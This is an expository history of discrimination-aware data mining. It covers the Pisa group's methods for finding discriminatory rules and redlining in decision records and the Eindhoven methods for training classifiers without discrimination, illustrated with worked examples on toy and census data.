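# Toon Calders, the Pisa group and the origins of discrimination-aware data mining

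## Data mining and discrimination before 2008

Discrimination-aware data mining is the study of how to find discrimination in data and keep it out of models learned from data. The name comes from *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), a conference paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, on discriminatory patterns in records of past decisions. A year later, Toon Calders and his doctoral student Faisal Kamiran, at Eindhoven University of Technology, began to publish on the related problem of how to train a model on biased records without passing the bias on. Researchers now treat the questions both groups studied as part of fairness in machine learning.

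### How a classifier learns from past decisions

Data mining is the automated search of large databases for patterns. In *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, Custers (2013) explains how it differs from ordinary statistics. A statistician usually starts with a hypothesis and too little data, whereas a data-mining program generates its own hypotheses and tests them against a database that may hold millions of records, some of them inevitably wrong.

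One of the most common tasks is classification. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled past cases how to assign new cases to a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". Each past case is a row in a table, with the applicant's attributes in the first columns and the decision, called the label, in the last. The program looks for the combinations of attributes that best predict the label, and its makers then test its accuracy on cases they held back from training. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) noted in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* that there was by then a large literature on such models for scoring credit and insurance risks, and that researchers had begun to propose them for choosing staff.

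When the labels are past decisions, a classifier is scored on how often it agrees with the people who made them. If those people were prejudiced, a classifier that copies their prejudice will score better than one that doesn't. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of employers who turn pregnant women away from certain jobs. The records will then show a strong association between pregnancy and refusal, and the classifier will learn it like any other pattern, possibly hidden so deep in the model that nobody notices.

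Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. It has years of records, and it counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. But for senior posts the companies had systematically favoured white men, so a model trained on the records will do the same. To show the arithmetic they use an invented table of ten job applicants. Sorted by the type of job, the outcomes look like this:

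| Job type | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Education | no applicants | 0 of 3 |
| All | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Here, sex is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. Women are the protected group, the people at risk of discrimination based on that attribute. The acceptance rate is 80% for men and 40% for women.

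Data miners often express such regularities as classification rules of the form "if these attribute values, then this class". The confidence of a rule is the share of cases meeting its conditions that also have its outcome. In the table, "if female, then refuse" has a confidence of 60%, because three of the five women were refused. The rule "if the job is in education, then refuse" has a confidence of 100%.

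### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

The law recognises two forms of discrimination, and the difference matters to anyone who trains a classifier. Direct discrimination openly treats a person less favourably on a forbidden ground. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) gives the example of a restaurant that refuses to serve Roma people. Indirect discrimination works through a requirement that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended this. In the landmark American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that needed no literacy, which excluded most black applicants.

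A requirement with unequal effects can be lawful. Once a complainant has shown the adverse effect, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, who can offer an objective justification by showing that the requirement pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Romei and Ruggieri give the example of a transport company, which may require a truck-driving licence although fewer women than men hold one. Among the ten applicants, the women did at least as well as the men within each type of job for which both sexes applied, and the whole gap comes from three women who applied for jobs in education. Whether that is discrimination depends on why those applications failed, which the table does not record.

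The obvious way to avoid direct discrimination, deleting the sensitive attribute before training, can widen the gap between groups. If the bureau removes the column for sex, a classifier can still use the type of job. The simple policy "accept for board and healthcare, refuse for education" reproduces nine of the ten past decisions, but it accepts all five men and only two of the five women. This increases the gap in acceptance rates between the sexes from 40 percentage points to 60.

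The redlining effect is discrimination that persists after the sensitive attribute is deleted, because other attributes act as proxies for it. The term comes from American lenders and insurers who, as Custers recounts, used a red line on a map to mark the neighbourhoods where they would not do business, many of them black inner-city districts. A postcode in a database does not record ethnicity, but it predicts ethnicity well where people of one ethnic group live close together, so it can have the same effect.

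The effect is easy to produce with real data. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases by a series of questions, on US census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When the attributes included sex, the share of men the tree classed as high-income was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without sex, the difference was 16.65 points, so deleting it did not narrow the gap. On Dutch census data from 2001, where the task was to predict whether people held a prestigious occupation, deleting sex narrowed the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92, which is still large. How much deletion helps depends on how well the remaining columns predict the deleted one, and the person deleting it cannot tell in advance how much it will help.

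Some statutes also cover traits associated with a protected group. Kamiran and Calders cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which forbids less favourable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex" of the person concerned. Under such a provision, an organisation gains little by showing that its software never received the applicant's sex.

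One could also delete proxies for sex or ethnicity, but almost every useful attribute correlates with one or the other to some degree, and each deletion reduces accuracy.

### Earlier research on fair decisions

Psychologists who studied tests had worked on the mathematics of fair selection forty years earlier. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 raised the question of whether educational and employment tests discriminated on grounds the Act forbade. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, proposed that a test is biased with respect to a group if one prediction formula, applied to everybody, consistently gives too high or too low a result for that group's members. She compared admission-test scores with later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias against black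 students.

Others objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select people unfairly. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. The same year, Darlington restated the competing definitions in terms of correlations. He proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership. He also mentioned, only briefly, a "starkly simple" criterion that scores should not correlate with group membership. The Eindhoven researchers later adopted a nearly equivalent measure. In 1973 Cole proposed that, among people who would succeed, the test should select the same proportion from every group.

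This work largely stopped after a special journal issue in March 1976. Researchers had found many definitions but no technical basis for choosing among them, and several concluded that the choice was a matter of values. One practical remedy that did spread was ranking candidates only against others of their own ethnic group. The US employment service did this from 1981 until Congress banned the practice in 1991.

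The testing literature had a serious limitation for someone with a large database of decisions. Nearly all its criteria compare a score with a later measure of success, such as college grades. A bank has no such measure for the applicants it refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Thorndike himself warned that the definitions assumed the measure of success was unbiased, and that assumption is in doubt for a record of past hiring decisions. The test researchers also knew beforehand which groups they wanted to compare, usually black and white candidates, so they did not need a method for finding the groups.

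In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", in which they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three kinds of bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or the designers' own attitudes, technical bias comes from limitations or choices in the engineering, and emergent bias appears later, when the users or the setting change. A classifier trained on prejudiced decisions is a clear example of preexisting bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum argued that freedom from bias should be one of the standards for judging a system's quality. They offered a conceptual framework and worked through individual cases, but gave no way to measure bias in a table of decisions and no procedure for correcting a model.

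Economists had the most experience with actual records. Gary Becker published a theory of discrimination in 1957, and a large empirical literature on wages, hiring and lending followed. Economists also studied causes other than prejudice. For example, a bank may use ethnicity to guess whether an applicant's relatives would help with repayments after a job loss, because it cannot observe this directly. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it is illegal even when it is profitable.

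A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston shows how careful and laborious such work could be. Data that lenders had to disclose for 1990 showed that those in the Boston area refused black and Hispanic mortgage applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones. The lenders replied that the figures left out credit histories and other legitimate grounds for refusal. So Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, asked them for the missing information on every black and Hispanic application for a conventional mortgage and on a random sample of 3,300 white ones. They then used a statistical model of the lenders' decisions to test whether race still mattered after accounting for finances, employment and neighbourhood. The ratio fell to about 1.6. Lenders would have refused 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics as the white applicants, compared with 11%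 of white applicants.

The lenders' objection therefore explained much of the disparity, but a substantial part remained. The study also showed why supervisors rarely caught lenders discriminating. Most applications, from all groups, had some flaw that could justify a refusal. Munnell and colleagues concluded that bias was very hard to document at a single institution, especially one with few minority applicants, and they could detect it only by pooling many applications.

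The Boston researchers tested a hypothesis they had chosen in advance, about race and about the market as a whole. But discrimination may affect only a particular group in a particular situation that nobody thinks to check. Ruggieri and colleagues imagine a lender whose records show no difference between men and women overall, although older women find it extremely difficult to get a car loan. With dozens of attributes, each with several values, the number of such combinations is enormous. An analyst can check any one of them with standard statistics, but established methods did not help analysts find which ones to check.

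Data miners had come closest to the problem of discrimination through their work on privacy. Around 2000 they began to develop privacy-preserving data mining, a set of techniques for extracting patterns from personal data without exposing individuals. They knew that removing names was not enough, because someone may be able to identify people in an anonymised table by combining it with outside information. Redlining has the same structure, in that a harmless-looking rule about a postcode turns out to be a rule about ethnicity when it is combined with census figures.

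Privacy techniques keep unauthorised people from learning secrets, whereas discrimination is mostly done by people who are entitled to see the data and may not realise they are discriminating. An applicant's sex, for example, is seldom a secret. Ruggieri and colleagues report that Chris Clifton's 2003 tutorial on privacy-preserving data mining included a slide warning of the danger of building classifiers that discriminate by race in home loans. A method for dealing with that danger came only later.

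### The researchers

Calders worked on mining patterns in databases before he studied discrimination. His doctoral thesis at the University of Antwerp was *Axiomatization and deduction rules for the frequency of itemsets* (2003). An itemset is a combination of attribute values, such as "female, applied in education", and its frequency is the share of records that contain it. The confidence of a rule is one such frequency divided by another. A search for frequent itemsets can return far more than anyone can use, and in *Mining All Non-Derivable Frequent Itemsets* (2002), Calders and Goethals addressed this problem by looking for the redundant ones. According to the biography accompanying his later talk *Machine-learning discrimination*, Calders joined Eindhoven as an assistant professor in 2006 and stayed until 2012, and his research included building pattern mining into database systems.

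Kamiran wrote his doctoral dissertation at Eindhoven on classification without discrimination. By 2013, when he published a book chapter with Calders and Pechenizkiy, he was at Lahore Leads University in Pakistan.

Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini all worked in Pisa's department of computer science. Pedreschi also belonged to the KDD (knowledge discovery in databases) Lab there, an affiliation that appears on *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (2011), by Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues. The Pisa group's papers on discrimination, like Calders's thesis, build on frequent itemsets and the rules that a program can derive from them, and the 2010 journal version by Ruggieri and colleagues carries the subject heading "Database Applications". This doesn't show that all three had spent their earlier careers on pattern mining, but when Calders read their first paper, he would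 have recognized its technical language from his own doctorate.

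## Pisa, 2008–2010: finding discrimination in records of decisions

The Pisa group's method automatically searches for situations that an analyst would not think to check. Pedreschi and colleagues introduced it in their 2008 conference paper. Ruggieri and colleagues gave the full account in the 2010 journal version, which added a second way to infer hidden discrimination, a second dataset and running times.

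The analyst supplies a table of past decisions, a list of groups that may have suffered discrimination, and a criterion for unlawful discrimination. The program must find every combination of group and context that meets the criterion. A context is a subset of the records that share certain attribute values, such as all car loan applications from people who rent their homes.

### Extended lift and the threshold alpha

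The analyst can define a group by several attributes at once, such as the older women in the car-loan example. Ruggieri and colleagues explain why with the superstition that a black cat crossing your path is a bad omen. People who believe this have nothing against cats, the colour black or crossing a path.

The program extracts classification rules of the form "if group A and context B, then outcome C". A high confidence alone means little, because the lender may refuse nearly everyone in that context. The program therefore compares each rule with the same rule minus the group:

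extended lift = confidence of "A and B, then C" ÷ confidence of "B, then C"

Suppose that 25% of all applicants in New York receive a bad credit rating, but 75% of black applicants there do. The rule "if New York, then bad credit" has a confidence of 0.25, and "if black and New York, then bad credit" has a confidence of 0.75. The extended lift is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

The companies refused 40% of the employment bureau's ten job applicants and 60% of the women among them, so the extended lift for women is 1.5. If the context is jobs in education, the lift falls to 1, because all three applicants were women and the companies refused them all. Changing the context can thus make a disparity disappear, or reveal one that does not appear in the overall figures.

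Alpha is the threshold at which a lift counts as discriminatory. With alpha at 3, the program flags the rule about black New Yorkers, and with alpha at 4 it does not. Ruggieri and colleagues describe alpha as "the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination", but they leave its value to the user, who might be an internal auditor, a regulator or a consumer council. The 3 in their examples is illustrative and does not come from a statute. Ruggieri and Turini wrote in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that laws or regulators should support the choice of a similar threshold in a later method. They cited the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the comparison group's as initial evidence of adverse impact.

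Extended lift compares the protected group with everyone in the context, including the group itself, which makes the disparity look smaller than a comparison with only the others would. If a fifth of the New York applicants were black, the lender would be giving bad ratings to 12.5% of the others. Black applicants would then be six times as likely as the others to get a bad rating, although the extended lift is only 3.

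The size of the lift also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In a German bank's data, 84.6% of non-single women who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account received a good rating, against 96.3% of everyone in that context, a lift of 0.88. The disparity looks much larger when the analyst counts bad ratings, which went to 15.4% of these women (two out of only thirteen) and 3.7% of everyone, a lift of 4.15. For decisions with two possible outcomes, Ruggieri and colleagues therefore use a stricter test that takes the larger of the two lifts.

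### Inferring discrimination from a postcode

Many tables do not record ethnicity, so the program cannot extract any rule that mentions it. For these tables, the Pisa group combined the rules the program can extract with outside information, such as census figures.

In their example, 95% of applicants from the New York neighbourhood with postcode 10451 get a bad rating, treated here as a refusal for simplicity. According to the census, 80% of the people there are black. Out of 100 applicants from the neighbourhood, 80 are black and the lender refuses 95. Even if all five accepted applicants are black, the lender has refused 75 of the 80 black applicants. Their refusal rate is therefore at least 93.75%, which is 3.75 times the city rate of 25%.

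The calculation assumes that the applicants have the same ethnic make-up as the residents counted in the census. An error in this assumption would matter little here because the refusal rate is so high. If only half the applicants were black, the lender would still have refused at least 45 out of 50 black applicants.

The conclusion compares black people in this neighbourhood with New Yorkers in general. It shows that the lender avoids a mostly black district, which is how redlining works. It does not show that the lender treats black residents worse than their white neighbours, of whom it refused at least 15 out of 20.

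To draw a conclusion about a whole group, the analyst also needs to know how many of its members have the proxy attribute, which here is the postcode. The general bound uses three proportions, all measured within the context:

- γ is the share of people with the proxy who get the bad outcome.
- β₂ is the share of people with the proxy who belong to the protected group.
- β₁ is the share of the protected group who have the proxy.

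Among people with the proxy, those who belong to the group and those who get the bad outcome must overlap by at least β₂ + γ − 1. In the neighbourhood this is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75, the 75 people in the count above. Multiplying by β₁/β₂ turns this from a share of the people with the proxy into a share of the group:

share of the group with the bad outcome ≥ (β₁ ÷ β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1)

Dividing the result by the bad-outcome rate for the whole context gives a minimum for the extended lift. In the redlining example, the group consists of black people who live in the neighbourhood, so β₁ is 1. For black New Yorkers as a whole, β₁ would be much smaller. If one in ten lived there, the formula would give a minimum refusal rate of only about 9%, which is below the city average and so is not evidence of discrimination.

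Ruggieri and colleagues checked the bound on the German data by hiding the sensitive attributes and comparing the inferred lift with the real one. In one context, 16.7% of people aged about 30 or younger had bad ratings, compared with 2.7% of everyone. They assumed the analyst knew that at least 95% of these young people were non-single women, and that at least 70% of the non-single women were that young. The formula then guarantees a lift of at least 3.19 for non-single women, and the actual value was 3.37. The guarantee is sensitive to errors in this background knowledge, and dropped to 1.93 when they lowered the 95% to 90%.

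The second method, new in 2010, infers how a group fared from the results of everyone outside it. For example, suppose half of 100 single men in a particular job and housing situation are foreign workers. If 90 of the men have good ratings, including all 50 nationals, then 40 of the 50 foreign workers have good ratings. The foreign workers' rate of bad ratings is therefore 20%, twice the average of 10%. The method requires only the group's share of the context, but the result again depends on how precisely the analyst knows it. If the analyst knows the share only to within half a percentage point, the guaranteed lift falls from 2 to 1.62.

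### Experiments on two bank datasets

The German credit data, a public dataset that many researchers use for testing, describes 1,000 account holders and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. Ruggieri and colleagues listed four protected groups: non-single women, people over about 52, foreign workers, and unemployed or unskilled non-residents. The list also included every combination of these groups.

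They varied the minimum support, which is the share of records that must contain a pattern before the program considers it. A low minimum lets the program find small niches, but the number of rules rises steeply:

| Minimum support | Records needed | Rules naming a protected group | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.45 million | 1.27 million |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.4 million | 5.3 million |
| 0.3% | 3 | 20 million | 15.9 million |

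Computing time was not an obstacle. After other software had found the frequent itemsets, extracting and checking the rules took about eleven minutes on an ordinary PC, even at the lowest setting.

The highest lifts came from the smallest groups. Non-single women with no known savings had bad ratings 1.52 times as often as everyone with no known savings, a lift well below an alpha of 3. Older non-single women who wanted to buy a used car had bad ratings 6.06 times as often as everyone with that purpose, but this rule covers three women. One rule about older people with large savings reached a lift of 9. Of the 18 people in its context, two had bad ratings, and those two were the only older people among the 18.

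The search also turned up favourable treatment. Among people who had just started a job and had no known property or guarantor, non-single women received good ratings 2.14 times as often as average. Ruggieri and colleagues suggest that such a pattern might reflect affirmative action.

To test the redlining inference on a large scale, the researchers removed the protected attributes and gave the program background rules computed from the complete data. At a minimum support of 0.3%, it inferred 390 rules with a lift of at least 4. But the program had millions of exact background rules, while the researchers estimated that an analyst would have a few thousand from surveys, statistics or experts. When they allowed only background rules with three conditions or fewer, the best inference produced two rules with a lift of 2.45. The method can expose strong hidden disparities, but only for someone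 who already has very detailed information about who lives or works where.

The second dataset came from a 1999 data-mining competition at PKDD, a European conference. It records whether clients repaid 827 bank loans without trouble, but contains no decisions by the bank that could be discriminatory. Ruggieri and colleagues used it to look for patterns that could lead a bank into statistical discrimination. For instance, among clients who lived in high-crime districts, had no credit card and had taken loans of roughly three years, those over 56 had trouble repaying 6.17 times as often as the average. This pattern is based on about three clients who had trouble. A bank that turned it into a lending rule would discriminate by age.

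Removing age from the table would not eliminate the risk of discrimination. In one context, 25% of clients from districts with at most two towns had trouble repaying, compared with 6% of all clients in that context. All the clients from those districts were over 56, and 80% of the older clients in the context lived there. Ruggieri and colleagues reported a lift of at least 4.2 for older people, but their formula gives 3.3 with these figures, because a fifth of the older clients lived elsewhere. At a minimum support of 1%, the inference found no rule with a lift of 1.05 or more.

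These experiments show that an exhaustive search is practical and that the bounds can be close to the true values. Nobody knows which of the German ratings were unfair, so the experiments cannot establish how many of the flagged rules reflect discrimination.

### Significance tests and prevention

A lift based on three people may be due to chance, so Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) added tests of statistical significance in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*. For each rule, they count how many people inside and outside the protected group did and did not obtain the benefit. From these four counts they calculate several measures of discrimination and test whether chance could explain the difference. Ruggieri and colleagues note that courts usually expect such tests, especially when a case involves few people.

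Testing rules one at a time is a problem when the program has searched millions of them. Among the German applicants who wanted to buy a used car, 16.5% had bad ratings. If each of the three older women in the example had independently faced that risk, all three would have received bad ratings about once in 220 trials. This is strong evidence if the analyst already suspected the bank of mistreating these particular women, but weak evidence if the rule is one of 20 million, because many rules will look as striking by chance.

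The 2009 paper also dealt with preventing discrimination. Pedreschi and colleagues looked for discrimination in classifiers trained on biased decisions. They also corrected discriminatory rules in rule-based classifiers by altering the rules' confidence, and tried this on CPAR, an existing program that learns such classifiers.

The Pisa group was concerned with prevention from the start. The abstract of its 2008 paper discusses mined rules that an organisation might use to approve credit or benefits, and concludes that guaranteeing the absence of discrimination is "a non trivial task". By 2010 Ruggieri and colleagues had separated discovery from prevention and outlined three strategies for prevention: changing the training data, as Kamiran and Calders did at Eindhoven, changing the learning algorithm, or correcting the finished model, as the Pisa group had done with CPAR. Both groups therefore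 worked on prevention, though they differed in emphasis.

### From a disparity to evidence

The method cannot flag a group that the analyst has left off the list, and it cannot detect redlining unless the analyst supplies information that links the proxy to the group. It also returns far more rules than anyone can read.

To help analysts work with the large number of rules, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) built *DCUBE*, a system that stores the rules in an Oracle database and lets analysts search them with SQL, the standard database language. They demonstrated it at SIGMOD, a leading database conference, and invited the audience to write their own queries.

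An analyst can also rank the rules and investigate only the top ones, but the ranking depends on the measure. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of women and 2% of men. Women are five times as likely to be refused, yet their acceptance rate is 92% of the men's, which looks almost equal. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012) write in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* that the EU Court of Justice has emphasized the ratio of refusal rates more, whereas American courts mainly use the ratio of acceptance rates. They ranked rules from the German data by each measure and compared the top 1,000. The list based on acceptance rates left out a rule with a refusal ratio of 7.8 and included one with a refusal ratio of 1.24. An analyst who follows one legal tradition may therefore miss the worst cases by the other's standard.

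Even a large and statistically significant disparity may have a lawful explanation. The Pisa group accepted this and described the top-ranked rules as prima facie evidence, which an analyst must then examine for legal relevance. In *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (2009), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini combined rule mining with logical reasoning about legal concepts such as the genuine occupational requirement, a condition that is really necessary for the job.

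The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* give an example from that work. An employer in New York rejects 58% of women and 81% of applicants who cannot drive a truck, and 91% of the women cannot drive one. If the job involves driving trucks, the driving requirement seems to explain the women's rejections, and under the test, it counts as a nearly complete explanation. But rates for whole groups cannot rule out that the employer rejected every woman who could drive. Out of 100 women, it could have rejected all 9 who could drive and 49 of the 91 who could not, for a total of 58.

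Situation testing looks for discrimination by comparing individuals. Investigators send out pairs of testers who are alike in everything relevant except a trait such as sex or ethnicity, and see whether they get the same treatment. In 2011 Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea to existing records, using a standard technique called k-nearest neighbours. For each woman whom a lender refused, the program finds a fixed number of the most similar women and the same number of the most similar men, judging similarity only by attributes that the lender may lawfully consider. If the lender refused three of the four most similar women but only one of the four most similar men, the difference in refusal rates is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. When the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the program marks the woman as a probable victim of discrimination.

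This method answers several objections to the rules. It compares people with similar qualifications, and it can use age or income directly, whereas rule mining first has to divide them into bands. The analyst can also train a simple classifier on the marked cases to describe who was affected, instead of reading thousands of rules. According to the slides, 60% of non-single women in the German data had a difference of at least 10 points. In a decision tree, the affected women were those without dependents who had asked for small loans.

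Luong and colleagues also used the method to prevent discrimination, by changing the recorded refusals of probable victims to acceptances before training a classifier. On US census data, this substantially reduced discrimination with a small loss of accuracy.

The first tests used public benchmark data. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013) applied the approach to a real case of possible bias against women in an Italian competition for research funding, which had 3,790 applications. They used data mining to find suspicious contexts and then tested these with statistical regression. They argued that regression alone can only test a hypothesis about the dataset as a whole.

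Situation testing on records still requires the analyst to define similarity. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls this a drawback of individual comparisons in general, and describes how Lenders and Calders built on the Pisa method by learning each attribute's weight from the data.

Another problem arises when the attributes used for matching are themselves affected by sex or ethnicity. If women earn less because of discrimination, comparing a woman with men on the same low income hides part of her disadvantage. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) therefore estimate what her other attributes would have been if she were a man, and compare her with men who resemble that estimate. In their tests, this method found more cases of discrimination than the original one. It also requires a causal model of how sex affects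 the other attributes, which is stronger background knowledge than the census figures in the redlining example.

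## Eindhoven, 2009–2013: training classifiers that do not discriminate

An employment bureau that finds discrimination in its records still has to decide what to do with the next applicant. Kamiran and Calders (2009) presented their first paper on this problem at a conference in Karachi in February 2009. The fullest account of their early methods is the 2011 journal article that contains the table of ten job applicants.

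### The problem and the discrimination score

The task is to learn a classifier that is accurate on new cases and has a discrimination score near zero. This score is the rate of favourable outcomes in the favoured group minus the rate in the protected group. For the ten applicants, it is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. Researchers later called a score of zero demographic parity.

The score is one difference for the whole dataset, whereas the Pisa group's extended lift is a ratio that the program calculates separately for each context. Kamiran and Calders accepted that a ratio would be equally defensible, but they chose the difference because it is easy to interpret and because standard tests for comparing two proportions use it. A single overall figure can hide differences between subgroups. Black women may be at a disadvantage while white women are favoured, and the score for sex shows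 only the net result.

Kamiran and Calders added two conditions. The classifier may use the sensitive attribute during training but should not use it to judge a new applicant, since it would be contradictory to consult a person's sex to make decisions independent of sex. The share of favourable predictions should also roughly match the share in the records, because banks have limited money to lend and universities have limited places.

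The law sometimes requires equal treatment even where the groups really differ. Kamiran and Calders cite a March 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men after December 2012, although male drivers had more accidents. The methods also have uses unrelated to prejudice. If one interviewer in a hospital survey is quicker than the others to record anxiety, an analyst can treat the interviewer as the sensitive attribute and keep that habit out of the model.

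### Correcting the training data

Massaging changes some of the labels before training. The program relabels a number of refused women as accepted and the same number of accepted men as refused, which keeps the total constant. The number of swaps needed is:

swaps = score × number of women × number of men ÷ total

For the ten applicants, the number of swaps is 0.40 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. That swap raises the women's rate from 40% to 60% and lowers the men's from 80% to 60%.

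To choose the two people, the program trains an ordinary classifier on the biased data and uses it to estimate everyone's chance of acceptance. It promotes the refused woman with the highest chance, 40% (the other two have 2%), and demotes the accepted man with the lowest, 69%. Changing borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and these are also the cases where prejudice is most likely to have affected the decision.

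Reweighing gives some records more influence than others without changing their labels. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex and outcome were unrelated, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records. They actually make up 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5.

| Group | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
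| Women accepted | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Women refused | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Men accepted | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Men refused | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 10% | 2 |

With these weights, the two accepted women count as three people and the three refused women as two. The four accepted men also count as three and the one refused man as two, so both sexes have an acceptance rate of 60%. For learning programs that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicated some records and dropped others to get the same proportions. One version, which they called preferential sampling, duplicates and drops borderline cases first.

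Balanced training data do not guarantee a balanced classifier. Suppose a classifier uses only the job type and assigns each type the label with the greater total weight. On the reweighed data it still accepts everyone except the applicants for education, so the gap stays at 60 points. On the massaged data it accepts only the board applicants, three men and one woman, and the gap is 40 points. In their overview chapter *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) acknowledged that correcting the data gives no guarantee about the final classifier.

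They also warned that removing discrimination by sex might introduce discrimination by age. The ten applicants show how something like this can happen. The companies accepted five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives. Massaging demotes the one accepted non-native, a man, and promotes the one refused native, a woman. Men and women then have equal acceptance rates, but every native is labelled as accepted and every non-native as refused.

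### The price in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders proved how much accuracy a perfect classifier must give up. A perfect classifier reproduces every recorded label, so it has the same discrimination score as the data. If the number of acceptances must stay the same, the smallest possible loss is:

loss of accuracy = 2 × share of women × share of men × reduction in score

Accepting a refused woman and refusing an accepted man lowers the score with the fewest errors. Each swap creates two errors and lowers the score by 1 ÷ (number of women) + 1 ÷ (number of men). Dividing the number of errors by the reduction in the score gives the formula. For the ten applicants, the loss is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. This matches the massaged table, where two of the ten labels differ from the record.

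If the number of acceptances may change, the fewest decisions need changing when all the changes are made in the smaller group, and that group's share of the population replaces 2 × share of women × share of men. When the groups are the same size, the number of changes is the same either way. The bureau could accept two more women and keep its decisions on the men, which also changes two labels out of ten.

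A real classifier loses less accuracy than a perfect one when its predictions are changed to reduce discrimination, because a change sometimes corrects a mistake. If the changes are random, the expected loss is the perfect classifier's loss multiplied by 2 × accuracy − 1. The loss is smaller still if the program changes the least certain predictions.

In the census data on high incomes, the records have a discrimination score of 19.45 points. The decision tree without sex had a score of 16.65 points and an accuracy of 86.01%. Preferential sampling before training reduced the score to 3.32 points and the accuracy to 84.44%. By the formula for random changes, the same reduction in the score would have lowered accuracy by about four points instead of 1.6. When each person was classified by the seven most similar people in the training data, preferential sampling lowered the score from 17.93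 points to 0.11.

Kamiran and Calders corrected only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records. This makes the test of discrimination realistic, but it makes accuracy harder to interpret. The census labels record what people earned, so a prediction that disagrees with them is wrong. But when the labels are prejudiced hiring decisions, some predictions counted as errors are fairer than the employer's decisions. They conceded that insisting on accuracy was debatable when the labels came from a biased process, but kept the measure because any alternative would have required assumptions about which people had the wrong label.

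### Changing the classifier

The Eindhoven researchers also changed the classifiers themselves. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) modified naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each attribute as separate evidence about the class. One version adjusts the probability of a favourable decision. Another trains separate models for men and women and then balances them, so the user must know each new applicant's sex. The third adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination. The program estimates this variable by expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model to those guesses.

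The hidden-label model addresses biased labels most directly, because it treats the recorded decision as a distorted version of a fair one. But it depends on a correct account of how the distortion arose. When Kamiran and Calders compared methods on the census data at scores below four points, correcting the training data gave clearly better accuracy than the best naive Bayes result.

Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy turned to decision trees in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (2010). A tree-building program repeatedly splits the records by the question that best separates the classes. One common measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. Splitting the ten applicants by whether the job is in education lowers the average impurity from 0.48 to 0.17, while splitting them by ethnicity lowers it only to 0.32, so an ordinary program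 would make the education split first.

That question also separates women from men. The researchers therefore changed the criterion to favour questions that separate the classes well and the sexes poorly. The education question lowers the impurity for sex from 0.50 to 0.29, whereas the ethnicity question leaves it at 0.50. If the program subtracts the gain for sex from the gain for class, education scores about 0.1 and ethnicity 0.16. The program would now split on ethnicity or on university degrees, which tie for the highest score. Like massaging, this method protects only the attribute specified by the user.

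The new criterion did little by itself to reduce discrimination on the census data, a result that Kamiran and colleagues called a "surprising failure". A simpler method, which changes the tree after it is built, worked better. Each leaf assigns one class to everyone who reaches it, so the program can reverse the decisions of a few leaves, starting with the one that offers the greatest reduction in discrimination for each point of accuracy lost. In the researchers' example, reversing either of two leaves lowers the discrimination score by 10 points, but one reversal loses 10 points of accuracy and the other loses 30, so the program reverses the first leaf. On the census data, this method brought the score to zero with reasonably high accuracy. Unlike data correction, it can continue until the tree meets the target on a set of test records, but it works only for trees.

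### The Dutch research project

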